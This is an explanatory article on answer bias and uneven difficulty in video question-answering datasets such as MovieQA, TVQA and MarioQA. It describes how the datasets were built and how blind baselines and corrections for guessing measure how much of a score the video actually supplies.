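# Answer bias and uneven difficulty in video question-answering datasets: MovieQA, TVQA, MarioQA and their successors

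## What are video question-answering datasets, and what are they accused of?

Video question answering is an artificial intelligence task in which a program must answer a question, asked in ordinary language, about a video clip. A video question-answering dataset is a large collection of clips with questions and correct answers. Researchers train programs on one part and test them on another that they kept out of training. The task extends an older one for still images, where questions mostly concern what is in the picture and where. Video also allows questions about the order of events, their causes and people's motives. The task rests on the idea, stated by Tapaswi, Zhu and colleagues (2015) in *MovieQA*, that anyone who can answer arbitrary questions about a scene has shown that they understand it.

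*Recent Advances in Video Question Answering* (Patel, Parikh and Shastri, 2021) lists eighteen video question-answering datasets, with footage ranging from sitcoms and cartoons to screencast tutorials. It divides the task into multiple-choice questions, where the program picks from a few options, and open-ended questions, where it gets no options. Much of the argument about the quality of these datasets concerns MovieQA, TVQA and MarioQA.

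### The task in three datasets

MovieQA has 14,944 questions about 408 films. For 6,462 of the questions, the program can use clips from the film, which average about 200 seconds. Each question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, called distractors. *A Read-Write Memory Network for Movie Story Understanding* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2017) includes several real examples, one of them about *Forrest Gump*: "Why does Forrest undertake a three-year marathon?" The correct answer is that he is upset that Jenny left, goes for a run one morning and keeps going. The distractors are that he wants to find Jenny, get back in shape, raise awareness for cancer, or travel the country without driving.

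*TVQA* (Lei, Yu and colleagues, 2018) uses the same five-option format for 152,545 questions about six American television series. Each clip lasts 60 to 90 seconds and has subtitles that name the speaker. The questions have one part that asks something and another that specifies the moment with "when", "before" or "after". The sample question on UNC Chapel Hill's *TVQA Dataset* page asks what Robin, a character in *How I Met Your Mother*, has in her hand while she talks to Ted about Zoey. The options are a martini glass, nachos, her purse, Marshall's book and a beer bottle. The answer is the beer bottle, and the relevant moment is in the first nine seconds of the clip.

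Mun, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *MarioQA*, used software to generate 187,757 questions about clips from recordings of a Super Mario game. The clips last three to six seconds and have no subtitles. One question asks which enemy Mario's stomp killed after he hit a coin block, and the answer is Goomba, a common monster in the game. For every question, the model being tested must choose from the same 57 possible answers, which include enemies, places and numbers. Patel and colleagues list MarioQA as multiple-choice, which is a loose description. Four distractors written for a particular question may contain several clues to its answer, but a fixed list contains none.

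All three teams report accuracy, the share of questions that the program answers correctly. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers instantly. When a program writes its own answer, a judge has to decide whether it is correct, and Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, used two language models as judges. They note that multiple choice is still the standard format for testing video understanding, although its structural drawbacks have been known since 2021.

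### How much of a score comes from the video

A program could score 60% on a five-option test by using the clip well or by guessing well without it. To find out which, researchers test the same program with and without the clip and compare both scores with the 20% expected from random guessing.

Chance is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 20% with five options. MarioQA has 57 possible answers, so a uniform draw would be right less than 2% of the time. Mun and colleagues nevertheless report 12.66% to 16.96% for random guessing, depending on the subset of questions, presumably because their guesser drew only from answers of a fitting type, such as a number for a "how many" question. They separately report the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which is higher than chance.

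A blind baseline is a model or person that sees only the question and the answer options, without frames, subtitles or other information about the clip. The practice predates the video datasets. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces it through image question answering and tests of logical inference between sentences, where researchers hid one of the two sentences and measured how often a program could still label the pair correctly. *Video-Index* (2026), an audit of video benchmarks, still includes a blind test that prompts the model to "Guess the most likely answer from the question and options alone."

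How well a blind baseline does depends on what the model or person already knows. Someone who has seen *Titanic* can answer "How does Jack meet his end?" without a clip. That question is an example in the conference slides for *MovieQA* by Tapaswi, Zhu and colleagues (2016). A model may have only general knowledge, or researchers may first train it on the dataset's own questions without the clips, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did with the language model RoBERTa in *What Gives the Answer Away?*. Such a model can pick up the habits of the people who wrote the questions. Brown and colleagues train the blind model on most of the test set itself, then score it on the rest, to find patterns that an ordinary blind test misses. A low blind score from a model not trained on the dataset is therefore weak evidence that the dataset is free of such patterns.

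A blind test can also easily give the model information it is meant to withhold. Yang and colleagues objected to an earlier blind test of MovieQA because its word representations came from plot summaries of the films in the dataset, which gave the model indirect information about the films.

The blind gap is blind accuracy minus chance, which Piercy and colleagues describe as "the accuracy the question and options carry on their own". The visual gain is accuracy with the video minus accuracy without it. The term "visual gain" comes from *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). Brown and colleagues call the same difference the vision-blind gap.

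Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models take a test of 1,000 five-option questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 20% |
| Blind accuracy | 45% | 55% |
| Blind gap | 25 points | 35 points |
| Accuracy with the video | 60% | 66% |
| Visual gain | 15 points | 11 points |

Of Model A's 60%, 20 points come from chance, 25 from the wording and 15 from the clip. Model B would rank higher on any public leaderboard, although the video helps it less. Anyone who saw only the 60 and the 66 would conclude that B is better at understanding video, when its whole improvement comes from what it can do without the clip.

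The subtractions are only rough measures. Suppose Model A can work out a share *k* of the answers from the text and guesses at random on the rest. Its blind accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.2. If that equals 0.45, *k* is about 0.31, so the model has textual grounds for about 31% of the answers, more than the 25-point gap suggests, and guesses another 14% correctly. Visual gain is a net figure. A gain of 15 points on 1,000 questions could mean that the model corrected 150 answers when given the video, or that it corrected 200 and got 50 others wrong that it had previously got right. In a dataset with subtitles, the blind baseline has to exclude the subtitles as well as the video.

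Piercy and colleagues point out that above-chance blind accuracy could come from general expectations about language, flaws in the benchmark, or the model having seen the test questions during training, and that the accuracy alone cannot show which.

One possible cause is answer bias, a regularity in the questions or options that makes the right answer easier to guess without the clip. In the Forrest question, the right option has 17 words and the others have between 5 and 11. One question doesn't prove a bias, but if right options are longer across a whole dataset, a program can score higher by preferring long ones.

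A shortcut is any way of reaching the right answer without the understanding the question was meant to test, so the term covers more than answer bias. Answering from memory of *Titanic* is a shortcut, even if the question and its options are perfectly balanced. So is eliminating options by common sense, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of a question that asks where a person is pouring cooking oil and offers the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok. Some shortcuts require part of the clip. Lei and colleagues tested a method that picks whichever option shares the most distinctive words with the subtitles, and a blind baseline would not reveal this shortcut.

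### The accusation of 2019

In *Constructing Hierarchical Q&A Datasets for Video Story Understanding* (2019), Heo, On and colleagues thought video question answering could serve as a Turing Test for story understanding, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machine intelligence by conversation. By story they meant what a narrative tells, as opposed to how a film or a book tells it, and they considered working out which event caused which a key part of understanding a story. They complained that the makers of existing datasets had not given careful thought to "understanding of video story", which, they wrote, left the datasets "highly-biased" and with a "lack of variance in question difficulty". They named MovieQA, TVQA, MarioQA, PororoQA (questions about a cartoon series) and TGIF-QA (questions about short animated images).

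These are two separate charges, and either can be true without the other. A dataset's questions could range from very easy to very hard and still give away the answers in their wording, or they could all be equally simple but have answers that are impossible to guess.

Heo and colleagues do not define "biased", so its meaning is not entirely clear. Elsewhere they offer their own criteria as a way to judge a dataset "in terms of bias and variance for dataset difficulty", which may mean that a biased dataset's questions cluster at one level of difficulty. In that case, the charge of bias is nearly the same as the charge of uneven difficulty. "Biased" could also mean answer bias, which would cast the most doubt on a reported score and which other researchers have been able to test.

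Heo and colleagues did not test either charge. They ran no blind baseline and labelled no sample of questions from any of the five datasets. They also did not mention the blind tests already published in the MovieQA, TVQA and MarioQA papers. Their closest approach to evidence was to sort whole datasets by how much footage a question needs. They grouped MarioQA and TGIF-QA with clips of under about ten seconds, and MovieQA and TVQA with scenes of one to three minutes. This gives little indication of how much the questions within each dataset differ. The 28 sample questions in their appendix, based on the sitcom *Friends*, only illustrate the difficulty levels they propose.

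Their explanation, neglect of story, is also open to doubt. It fits MarioQA, whose makers were interested in the order of events in a game. It fits MovieQA badly, since Tapaswi and colleagues set out to test story comprehension and put "Understanding Stories in Movies" in their title. Careful attention to plot also would not remove a difference in option length that hints at the answer. MarioQA is an odd target for criticism about difficulty, because Mun and colleagues deliberately built it in three subsets that require progressively harder reasoning about time.

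The charge reappeared almost word for word when Choi, On and colleagues (2021), in *DramaQA*, introduced a dataset about a Korean television drama. Earlier collections, they wrote, were "highly-biased and lack of variance in the levels of question difficulty". Again no measurement stands behind the sentence. Four of the 2019 authors also signed this paper, so the repetition adds no independent support, and the authors now had a rival dataset to recommend. (They were not sparing themselves, though: Byoung-Tak Zhang, an author of both papers, had also co-written PororoQA.)

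Choi and colleagues briefly criticize particular datasets. They argue that text alone is enough to answer most PororoQA questions, and that MovieQA's questions are poorly tied to the footage because the question writers worked from plot summaries. Their criticism of TVQA+, a later version of part of TVQA with extra annotation, is that most of its questions depend on moments shorter than 15 seconds. These criticisms concern which parts of a clip a question requires. A dataset could have all these flaws and its answers could still be hard to guess without the clip.

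The charge matters, even though those who made it did not prove it, because people read so much into these scores. Choi and colleagues propose to use them to evaluate "the degree of intelligence of the models". Piercy and colleagues observe that benchmark accuracy is "commonly interpreted as a measure of visual understanding". One application Tapaswi and colleagues had in mind was helping people with impaired sight. A person who asks such a system what is happening in the room does not supply five options, so a program that relied on the wording of the options would have no basis for an answer. Zhang and colleagues also warn that models trained on questions answerable from text may learn to exploit text patterns instead of connecting words with what is on the screen.

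If every question is about equally hard, accuracy barely changes until models reach that level and then rises sharply, so it does little to rank the models below it. Answer bias and uniform difficulty can also hide each other. A question meant to be hard, such as one about a character's motive, may be easy to guess from the options. In a dataset that looks well graded, a question's difficulty may therefore depend on how well the wrong options were written.

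## How were MovieQA, TVQA and MarioQA made?

The questions in a dataset depend a good deal on what their writers had to work with. MovieQA's question writers had a plot summary but no film, while TVQA's had a short clip with its subtitles. Software assembled MarioQA's questions from a record of events in the game. All three teams faced the same expense, because someone normally has to watch a video before writing a good question about it.

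### MovieQA: questions from plot summaries

For MovieQA, Tapaswi and colleagues collected 408 films with subtitles and took a plot synopsis of each, one to 20 paragraphs long, from Wikipedia. They wanted questions about the story, and the direct way to get them was to pay people to watch the films. Tapaswi (2016) called this "time-consuming, expensive, and hard to scale" in *Story Understanding through Semantic Analysis and Automatic Alignment of Text and Video*, a doctoral thesis that describes the work more fully.

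Watching all 408 films once would take more than 800 hours, at an average of about two hours each. The average synopsis has 35 sentences of about 20 words and takes a few minutes to read. Tapaswi also considered asking volunteers about films they remembered, but expected the questions to be uncontrolled and hard to tie to a particular scene. Synopses make questions easier to place in the film because each sentence corresponds to some stretch of it.

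MovieQA's hired annotators chose a film from a list of more than 1,300 and saw its synopsis one paragraph at a time. They could write as many questions of any kind as they liked, and averaged 5.4 per paragraph. For each question, they wrote the correct answer and marked the smallest set of synopsis sentences needed to pose and answer it. They were told to include enough context that someone who had seen the film but not read the synopsis could answer, which ruled out questions like "What are they talking about?"

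Next, annotators saw a paragraph and a question without the correct answer. They answered the question, wrote four distractors, and could reword the question if it was unclear. A distractor could be a misleading fact from the same paragraph or an answer suggested by common sense. For "Why does April die?", about the film *Revolutionary Road*, the distractors are an accident, suicide, a drug overdose and a shooting, all common-sense causes of death. The team compared the new correct answer with the original to check quality, and cleaned the validation and test questions once more.

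Tapaswi does not specify which of the two correct answers was among the five options. If it was the first-round answer, different people may have written the right and wrong options, and the right one could stand out by its style. If it was the second-round answer, one person wrote all five options and knew which was correct.

The last step in making MovieQA was adding footage. In-house annotators went through the synopses of 140 films and marked, to the second, where in the film each sentence takes place. Each question was already linked to particular sentences, so this also linked the questions about those films to clips. The work took about two hours per film and covered 6,462 questions (43% of the total), with an average of 2.66 clips each. The other 8,482 questions have no footage. The team released clips instead of whole films for copyright reasons.

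Using synopses therefore delayed much of the expense. The team eventually paid for roughly 280 hours of work with the footage of 140 films, about as long as it takes to watch them. The questions had already been written by then, so nothing the annotators saw on screen could influence what the questions were about.

The conference slides by Tapaswi and colleagues show how closely a question can follow its source. The synopsis of an *Indiana Jones* film includes the sentence "Indy escapes, but the local sheriff makes him return the crucifix", and the question is "Who makes Indy return the crucifix after escaping from the grave robbers?" The word in the script and subtitles is "cross". A program that has the synopsis can find the answer almost by matching words, while one that has the subtitles must at least connect a cross with a crucifix.

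Tapaswi's thesis gives a worse example, from the third *Star Wars* episode. The question is "What does Palpatine reveal to Anakin?" and the right option, about his knowledge of the dark side of the Force, repeats fourteen consecutive words of the synopsis. The synopsis uses the word "reveals" only in the next sentence, where Palpatine turns out to be a Sith Lord. That is arguably a better answer, but it is not among the options. The question could reasonably confuse a viewer of the film in a way that it would not confuse a reader of the synopsis.

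### TVQA: questions from people who watched

For TVQA, Lei and colleagues paid people to watch clips from 925 episodes, 461 hours in total, of *The Big Bang Theory*, *How I Met Your Mother*, *Friends*, *Grey's Anatomy*, *House* and *Castle*. They cut each episode every 60 or 90 seconds, using the shorter length for shows that consist mainly of conversation, such as *The Big Bang Theory*. They then shifted the cuts so that none fell in the middle of a subtitle sentence. This gave 21,793 clips, spread unevenly across the shows. *Friends* accounts for 37,357 questions and *Grey's Anatomy* for 9,989. The team also matched the subtitles to transcripts to add the speakers' names.

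Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the questions for TVQA. Each worker saw a clip with its subtitles and wrote seven questions about it. Every question had to have two parts, with the second identifying the moment, as in "What was House saying before he leaned over the bed?" People tend to identify a moment by what they can see, so Lei and colleagues expected that understanding the second part would often require the video, even if the answer was in the dialogue. For each question, the worker also marked the start and end of the relevant moment and wrote one correct answer and four wrong ones.

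A worker earned $1.30 per clip, or under 19 cents per question. At that rate, the whole dataset cost about $28,000 before any fees. The average question and its five options come to about 37 words, so for each clip a worker wrote about 260 words, marked fourteen time stamps and watched the clip at least once. To earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a worker would have had to finish a clip in under 11 minutes, or about a minute and a half per question.

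Paying annotators for each item they complete rewards speed. Tapaswi and colleagues paid their annotators by the hour for this reason. They feared getting short questions with single-word answers, and credited hourly pay with producing more thoughtful and complex ones. *FIBER* (2021) introduced a later fill-in-the-blank video dataset. Its team wanted varied answers, so it rewarded workers for the number they gave, but acknowledged that this "may have encouraged the annotators to make many judgments quickly" and so to make biased decisions. Neither team compared the two kinds of pay on the same task, so the size of the effect is unknown.

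TVQA's workers also had the dialogue as text, with names. That text is the quickest place for a hurried worker to find something to ask about.

Lei and colleagues used an online checker in the writing tool to reject any question that lacked the two-part form. They also collected the work in batches of 500 clips and read three questions per worker from each batch to see whether the questions, answers and time stamps made sense. For a worker who completed ten clips in a batch, the team would have read three of 70 questions. The checker could detect a "when" clause, but not whether anyone needed it to answer the question or whether the four wrong options were tempting.

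### MarioQA: questions from a game's log

Mun and colleagues made MarioQA without needing people to watch the footage or write each question by hand. They recorded 13 hours of *Infinite Mario Bros.*, a variant of the Nintendo game that generates endless random levels. The program running the game can log everything that happens. They chose a game partly because footage is easy to obtain and partly because events such as Mario stomping on something are unambiguous, whereas two people may disagree about what a character in a film is doing.

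The log contains eleven types of event: kill, die, jump, hit, break, appear, shoot, throw, kick, hold and eat. Each event has arguments, meaning details such as who did it, to whom and with what. The team's example is

kill(PGoomba, stomping)

which records that Mario killed a Para Goomba, a Goomba with wings, by stomping on it. The software turned this into a question as follows.

1. It chose the event as its target and randomly sampled a clip containing it. In this case the clip contains eight events.
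2. It checked that the target was unique in the clip. If Mario had stomped on two different enemies, a question about which enemy he stomped on would have two right answers, and the software would reject it.
3. It dropped one argument at random, here PGoomba, which leaves kill(?, stomping).
4. It picked a template that fits what remains: "What enemy did Mario kill ...?", with a gap for the method.
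5. It put the phrase "by stomping" into the gap, which completes the question "What enemy did Mario kill by stomping?"
6. It used the dropped argument as the answer: Para Goomba.

If the software had dropped the method instead, it would have produced kill(PGoomba, ?) and a question about how Mario killed it. The dataset's web page at POSTECH, the team's South Korean university, gives several such questions, such as "How did a flower die?", answered "by a shell". Other questions ask for a count, such as the number of coin blocks Mario hit, or a state, such as the kind of level he is in. More than half of the examples, those in the two harder subsets, also contain a condition about time, as in "Which item appeared after Mario held a shell?"

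People wrote MarioQA's templates, with several wordings for each type of question. Mun and colleagues used templates mainly to control how much reasoning a question requires, which they found hard to do when annotators write freely. Templates also made it possible to generate thousands more questions with almost no extra work.

MarioQA contains 187,757 examples but only 92,874 unique question-answer pairs. An example is a clip with a question and its answer, while a pair is only the text. "What is the current stage?" with the answer "cave" counts as one pair, no matter how many clips the software attached it to. Each pair occurs about twice on average, and the common ones presumably far more often. The questions use at most 168 different words and there are 57 possible answers, so the software was bound to produce the same text repeatedly. Some events are also much more frequent than others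 in the game, so the team limited how often the same pair could appear. Patel and colleagues use both figures, giving about 92,000 pairs in their text and 187,757 in their table.

Repeating a question is harmless, and even useful, if the answer varies with the clip, but if the answer stays the same, a program can learn to associate that question with that answer. How much the limit helped depends on where the team set it, and their paper gives no figure.

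MarioQA's footage repeats much more than its text. At three to six seconds each, its 187,757 clips would total 156 to 313 hours, but they come from 13 hours of recordings, so each second of gameplay must appear in 12 to 24 examples on average. Mun and colleagues split the examples at random, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and they describe no step that kept overlapping clips in the same set. A program may well have been tested on footage that it had largely seen in training.

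Knowing the rules of the game can also help someone answer a templated question without watching the video. In *Mario* games, jumping on a flower normally hurts Mario, so a player can rule out "by stomping" as an answer to "How did a flower die?"

### Other datasets of the period

Other teams divided the work between people and software differently. For PororoQA, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStory*, used 171 episodes of a children's cartoon, totalling 20.5 hours. They told Mechanical Turk workers to watch an episode and then write a question, a correct answer and four wrong ones, with every answer a full sentence of at least four words. After discarding vague and irrelevant questions they had 8,913, though their download page lists 8,834. Jang, Song and colleagues (2017), in *TGIF-QA*, paid 595 workers 5 cents per clip to note who did what in an animated image, and how many times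 or in what order. Software fitted these notes into templates and, for the multiple-choice questions, picked four wrong options from phrases elsewhere in the dataset by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Another 53,083 of TGIF-QA's 165,165 questions were generated automatically from existing captions. Fill-in-the-blank datasets needed the least labour, since software makes each question by removing a word or phrase from a sentence that describes a clip. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Uncovering Temporal Context for Video Question and Answering*, made 390,744 questions about 109,895 clips this way. Maharaj, Ballas and colleagues (2016), in *A dataset and exploration of models for understanding video data*, made 348,998 from audio descriptions, the narration that some films carry for blind viewers, and noted that the method "does not require extra manual work".

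Language models have since made written questions easier to produce as well, and some teams still use text in place of the video. *Harnessing Synthetic Preference Data for Enhancing Temporal Understanding of Video-LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt that gives GPT-4o-mini a caption summarising a video and requests three multiple-choice questions about the order of events. The prompt requires options that a person can choose between only by using the video, which GPT-4o-mini has not seen, and forbids options that a reader could rule out from the options alone. The prompt in *From Content to Knowledge* (2026) has a model search the footage itself. It instructs the model to outline the whole video, look for suitable moments, inspect individual frames to confirm the timing, and record the shortest stretch that contains the evidence. It also requires options of similar length and questions that cannot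 be answered by common sense alone. These rules are sensible, but someone still has to test whether the resulting questions follow them.

Shaar, Thymes and colleagues (2026) dropped the multiple-choice options in *MovieRecapsQA*. They create questions from lists of facts about a film, supply frames from a recap video along with the film's subtitles, and score free-form answers from 0 to 5 for relevance and factual accuracy. In 2016, Tapaswi had regarded open-ended answering as the real goal but settled for multiple choice because it was easier to mark.

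### What the teams said about one another

Nearly every team explained why earlier datasets were inadequate, usually to justify building a new one. MovieQA received the most criticism. Mun and colleagues argued that its questions require an understanding of the story that is almost impossible to get from pictures, and cited answers involving a cancelled tour and a corrupt business. Lei and colleagues said its questions focused on the plot and were less relevant to what is on the screen, because the annotators had worked only from summaries.

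Kim and colleagues had four objections to MovieQA. Most of the questions come without a scene, and the annotators wrote all of them without watching the films. The films have different characters and complicated plots, which makes it hard to train a program on them. The scene descriptions often contain information that the clip does not show. They tested only this last point, by having ten people rate 100 descriptions each from MovieQA and PororoQA, from 0 to 1, on whether they contained only what a viewer could see. MovieQA's descriptions scored 0.46 and PororoQA's 0.75. These ratings are not evidence about the questions.

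Three teams raised a sound objection about summaries, though a question that needs the synopsis would be hard for a blind baseline.

Jang and colleagues criticised earlier film datasets for either extending image questions by adding verbs to the possible answers or requiring long texts such as scripts. To show that their own dataset, TGIF-QA, was different, they counted the verbs in its answers and found that 38% were verbs of motion, such as "jump" and "turn", compared with 14% in MovieQA. Yet almost a third of TGIF-QA consists of questions that a program can answer from a single frame. Mun and colleagues had criticised Zhu and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank questions for the same weakness, which affects less than 2% of the examples in Mun and colleagues' dataset, MarioQA.

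Lei and colleagues, who came last, raised the most objections to earlier datasets. They considered the cartoon footage in PororoQA and the game footage in MarioQA unrealistic, and criticized TGIF-QA for its templates and short clips. They also objected that the four-second clips used by Maharaj and colleagues test only what is visible. For TVQA, they had people watch real television with its dialogue.

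Like the later criticisms by Choi and colleagues, these complaints mostly concern the source material, and hardly anyone asked whether the wording of earlier questions gave away the answers. Maharaj and colleagues came closest, noting that the choice of wrong options strongly affected scores on the dataset of Zhu and colleagues. They avoided the problem by offering no options. Lei and colleagues took great care over footage and dialogue, but had the same worker write the question, the right answer and the four wrong ones.

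### What the savings may have cost

A worker who writes many questions develops habits, such as putting more detail into true answers than false ones, or the reverse. A program can learn these habits in training and use them in testing if both contain the same worker's questions. Yang and colleagues recommended in 2020 that dataset makers use different annotators for training and testing. MovieQA's training and test sets share no films and TVQA's share no clips, but neither team describes separating the sets by annotator. In MarioQA, the equivalent of a shared annotator is a shared set of templates.

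All three teams used their published blind tests only to describe the finished dataset. None reports removing or rewriting the questions that turned out to be easy to guess. Such questions can be removed. For iVQA, a set of 10,000 clips with one question each, *Learning to Answer Visual Questions from Web Videos* (2022) excluded by hand the questions that a person could answer without watching. Yang and colleagues suggested checking while the questions are being written, by training a language model on them as they come in and showing annotators whether it can already guess the answers.

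Such a filter discards questions the team has already paid for. Dropping a quarter of TVQA's questions would have thrown away about $7,000 of work and made the dataset smaller when its makers were advertising its size.

The table links each decision to the questions it may have encouraged. The last column contains hypotheses, which the experiments in later sections test.

| Design choice | Where it occurs | Easy or guessable questions it may invite (hypothesis) |
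|---|---|---|
| Cheap source text instead of video | MovieQA's synopses, TGIF-QA's captions, the descriptions behind fill-in-the-blank sets | Questions that repeat the wording of the source, so that matching words is enough; questions whose names identify the film to anyone who has seen it |
| Pay per clip | TVQA, TGIF-QA | Quick questions about an obvious object or a line of dialogue; in TVQA, distractors that a hurried worker did not make plausible |
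| Same author for right and wrong options | TVQA, PororoQA, possibly MovieQA | Right options that are consistently fuller or more specific than the wrong ones; personal habits that a program can learn in training |
| Templates | MarioQA, TGIF-QA | Questions that only a few answers fit, so that the most common answer is a good guess |
| No blind test used as a filter before release | MovieQA, TVQA, MarioQA | Questions that common sense, or knowledge of the film, series or game, is enough to answer |

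## How often can the right answer be picked without the video?

Without the video, a language model trained on a dataset's questions picks the right answer almost half the time on TVQA and a little more than a third of the time on MovieQA. Chance is 20% on both, and people who haven't seen the video do much worse than the model. MarioQA's score without the video lies between the two, but the 20% chance level doesn't apply because its questions don't have five answer choices.

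### People

Tapaswi and colleagues gave 200 MovieQA questions to Mechanical Turk workers, who saw the five options but nothing about the story. Ten workers answered each question, and they were right 27.6% of the time. Some had probably recognised the film, for example from a mention of Darth Vader. When the team dropped the questions that revealed the film, accuracy on the remaining 135 fell to 24.7%, which implies about 34% on the 65 dropped questions.

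The 24.7% is weak evidence for the team's view that the questions are difficult. A sample of 135 questions is too small to say with confidence that 24.7% differs from 20%. The workers also earned a bonus for agreeing with the majority of the other workers, whether or not the majority was right. When nobody knows the story, that rewards choosing the option that looks most plausible, which could be a distractor, since the people who wrote the distractors were free to use common-sense answers.

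Lei and colleagues ran a larger test on 7,623 TVQA questions. They excluded the workers who had written the questions, and nobody answered the same question under two conditions. People scored 32.61% with only the question and options, and 89.41% when they also had the video and subtitles. Lei and colleagues attributed the 12.61 points above chance to people's knowledge of the shows. That is plausible, since all six series had large audiences, but they did not check it by dropping questions that revealed the series. That would have been hard, because a name like Sheldon is enough to identify the show.

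### Models trained on the questions

Lei and colleagues also trained a version of their model on only TVQA's questions and answer options. It scored 43.50% on the same 7,623 questions, about 11 points higher than people. They attribute this to the model's access to the statistics of the whole dataset. The model had trained on 122,039 other TVQA questions, while the workers had no practice.

Yang and colleagues ran a stronger test in 2020 with RoBERTa, a model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. They paired each question with each of its five options and fed RoBERTa one pair at a time. A small network on top scored each pair, and the highest-scoring option became the answer. They fine-tuned the model on the dataset's training questions and tested it on the validation questions. They did not use the validation scores to choose any settings, so tuning did not inflate the results.

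The fine-tuned model scored 37.33% on MovieQA and 48.91% on TVQA. The MovieQA score is almost as high as the 38.0% that Tapaswi and colleagues' best model reached with the subtitles in 2015.

Yang and colleagues then removed the questions as well, so that RoBERTa received only the options. It still scored 34.16% on MovieQA and 46.58% on TVQA. Including the questions had therefore raised accuracy by only two or three points, so most of the model's advantage over random guessing must have come from the options.

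When RoBERTa was frozen, so that only the small network on top learned from the dataset, blind accuracy dropped to 22.52% on MovieQA, barely above chance, and to 30.75% on TVQA. Most of the blind accuracy above chance on both datasets therefore appeared only after RoBERTa had trained on questions from the same source. Some of that gain may still come from general knowledge, because fine-tuning can also teach a model to use what it already knows.

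Blind scores on the same TVQA questions rose as language models improved. On the validation questions, Lei and colleagues' model scored 42.77% in 2018. By 2020, a model by Zekun Yang, Noa Garcia and colleagues had reached 46.88% with BERT, and RoBERTa did slightly better. A blind score is therefore a minimum estimate of how often the right answer can be picked without the video, because a better model may find clues that an earlier one missed.

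This also makes it risky to conclude that TVQA's questions are easier to guess than MovieQA's. RoBERTa had about twelve times as many training questions for TVQA as for MovieQA (122,039 against 9,848), so it had far more chances to learn regularities. People also scored higher on TVQA, but the two groups of workers answered under different conditions.

Zekun Yang's team reached 72.41% on TVQA when their model also had the video and subtitles, about 25.5 points above its blind score. For MovieQA, the best full result they cite is 48.87%, only 11.5 points above blind RoBERTa. That result is from Jasani, Girdhar and Ramanan (2019), who took their word representations from plot summaries, so the clips may not account for even all of this difference.

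### Allowing for lucky guesses

Some of a blind score is luck. Solving the earlier equation for *k*, the share of answers that a model can work out from the text, gives the usual correction for guessing:

*k* = (blind accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Corrected for chance, RoBERTa scores (0.4891 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 36%, on TVQA and (0.3733 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 22%, on MovieQA. The table applies the same correction to the other blind results.

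| Dataset | Who or what answered | Blind accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieQA | People, 200 questions | 27.6% | 10% |
| MovieQA | People, 135 questions that do not reveal the film | 24.7% | 6% |
| MovieQA | Frozen RoBERTa | 22.52% | 3% |
| MovieQA | Fine-tuned RoBERTa, options only | 34.16% | 18% |
| MovieQA | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 37.33% | 22% |
| TVQA | People | 32.61% | 16% |
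| TVQA | Frozen RoBERTa | 30.75% | 13% |
| TVQA | Lei and colleagues' model | 43.50% | 29% |
| TVQA | Fine-tuned RoBERTa, options only | 46.58% | 33% |
| TVQA | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 48.91% | 36% |

The correction assumes that a model either can identify the right answer or picks at random from all the options, but models can often rule out some of the wrong options and not others. Suppose a model can rule out two of the five options on every question and picks at random from the other three. It scores 33.3%, and the formula gives 16.7% as the share of questions it can answer without guessing, when the true share is zero. The 36% for TVQA is best read as a summary of how much the text helps, not as a particular set of questions that someone could remove.

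The formula also assumes that the text never points to a wrong option. If the text did so on 10% of TVQA's questions, the model would get fewer answers right by luck, so the share of answers it could work out would be about 39%.

Finally, the correction depends on using the right figure for chance. This figure is easy to find for questions with five options. RoBERTa could not have gained from the correct option appearing more often in one position, because it scored each option separately. Finding the right figure is the main difficulty with MarioQA.

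### Why 20% is the wrong yardstick for MarioQA

Mun and colleagues trained a model that saw MarioQA's questions but not its clips, and it scored 38.34%. Random guessing would score about 1.8%, because every question has 57 possible answers. The 20% chance level for MovieQA's five-choice questions doesn't apply here, so the model's 18-point margin over 20% can't be compared with the similar margin on MovieQA.

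One in 57, or 1.75%, is not a much better yardstick than 20%, because some answers are far more common than others. Someone who knows only that the question begins "Which enemy" will often be right by naming the most common enemy. The score from always giving the most common answer is more useful, and Mun and colleagues report it for each of their three subsets, alongside the blind model's score.

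| Subset | Most common answer | Blind model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference to the order of events | 37.85% | 39.79% | 1.94 points |
| Easy reasoning about the order of events | 32.29% | 35.67% | 3.38 points |
| Hard reasoning about the order of events | 39.00% | 39.65% | 0.65 points |

Mun and colleagues do not explain whether they picked one answer for a whole subset or one for each kind of question, but another of their results suggests the latter. A model they trained with the clip but not the question scored 21.29% on the simplest subset. If one answer had been right for 37.85% of that subset, this model could have scored 37.85% by always giving that answer. The most common answer must therefore have varied with the question, and the blind model seems to have learned little more than which answer usually goes with which kind of question.

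Weighted by the number of test questions, the most common answer is right about 36.2% of the time overall. The choice of yardstick makes a large difference to the correction for guessing:

| Yardstick | Its score | Blind model after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw from 57 answers | 1.75% | 37% |
| Mun and colleagues' random guesser | 14.5% | 28% |
| Five-option chance, which does not apply | 20% | 23% |
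| Most common answer | 36.2% | 3% |

The 37% measures everything a model can get from the text, including how often each answer occurs, while the 3% measures only what it gets beyond those frequencies. MarioQA's answers are easy to guess mainly because some of them are so common. Its blind model has no distractors to compare, whereas RoBERTa on TVQA got nearly all of its advantage from the answer options.

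The blind model's scores also depended on which questions it trained on. After training on only the simplest subset, it scored 24.65% and 26.50% on the other two subsets, well below what always choosing the most common answer would score. It reached the scores in the first table only after training on all three.

The best model that saw the clips scored 70.02% overall, about 32 points above the blind model. This is the clearest improvement from footage among the early models on the three datasets, though some of it may come from the likely overlap between training and test footage.

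Researchers still use the most-common-answer test. *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark about videos that present data, reports a score of 20.8% for random choice and 27.5% for always choosing the most common answer. Its team found the most common answer in four fifths of the videos and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every video had been tested once. On one of the benchmark's three levels, random choice would score 16.4% and the most common answer scored 31.5%, so a model's score of 30% there without the video would not show that it had understood the text.

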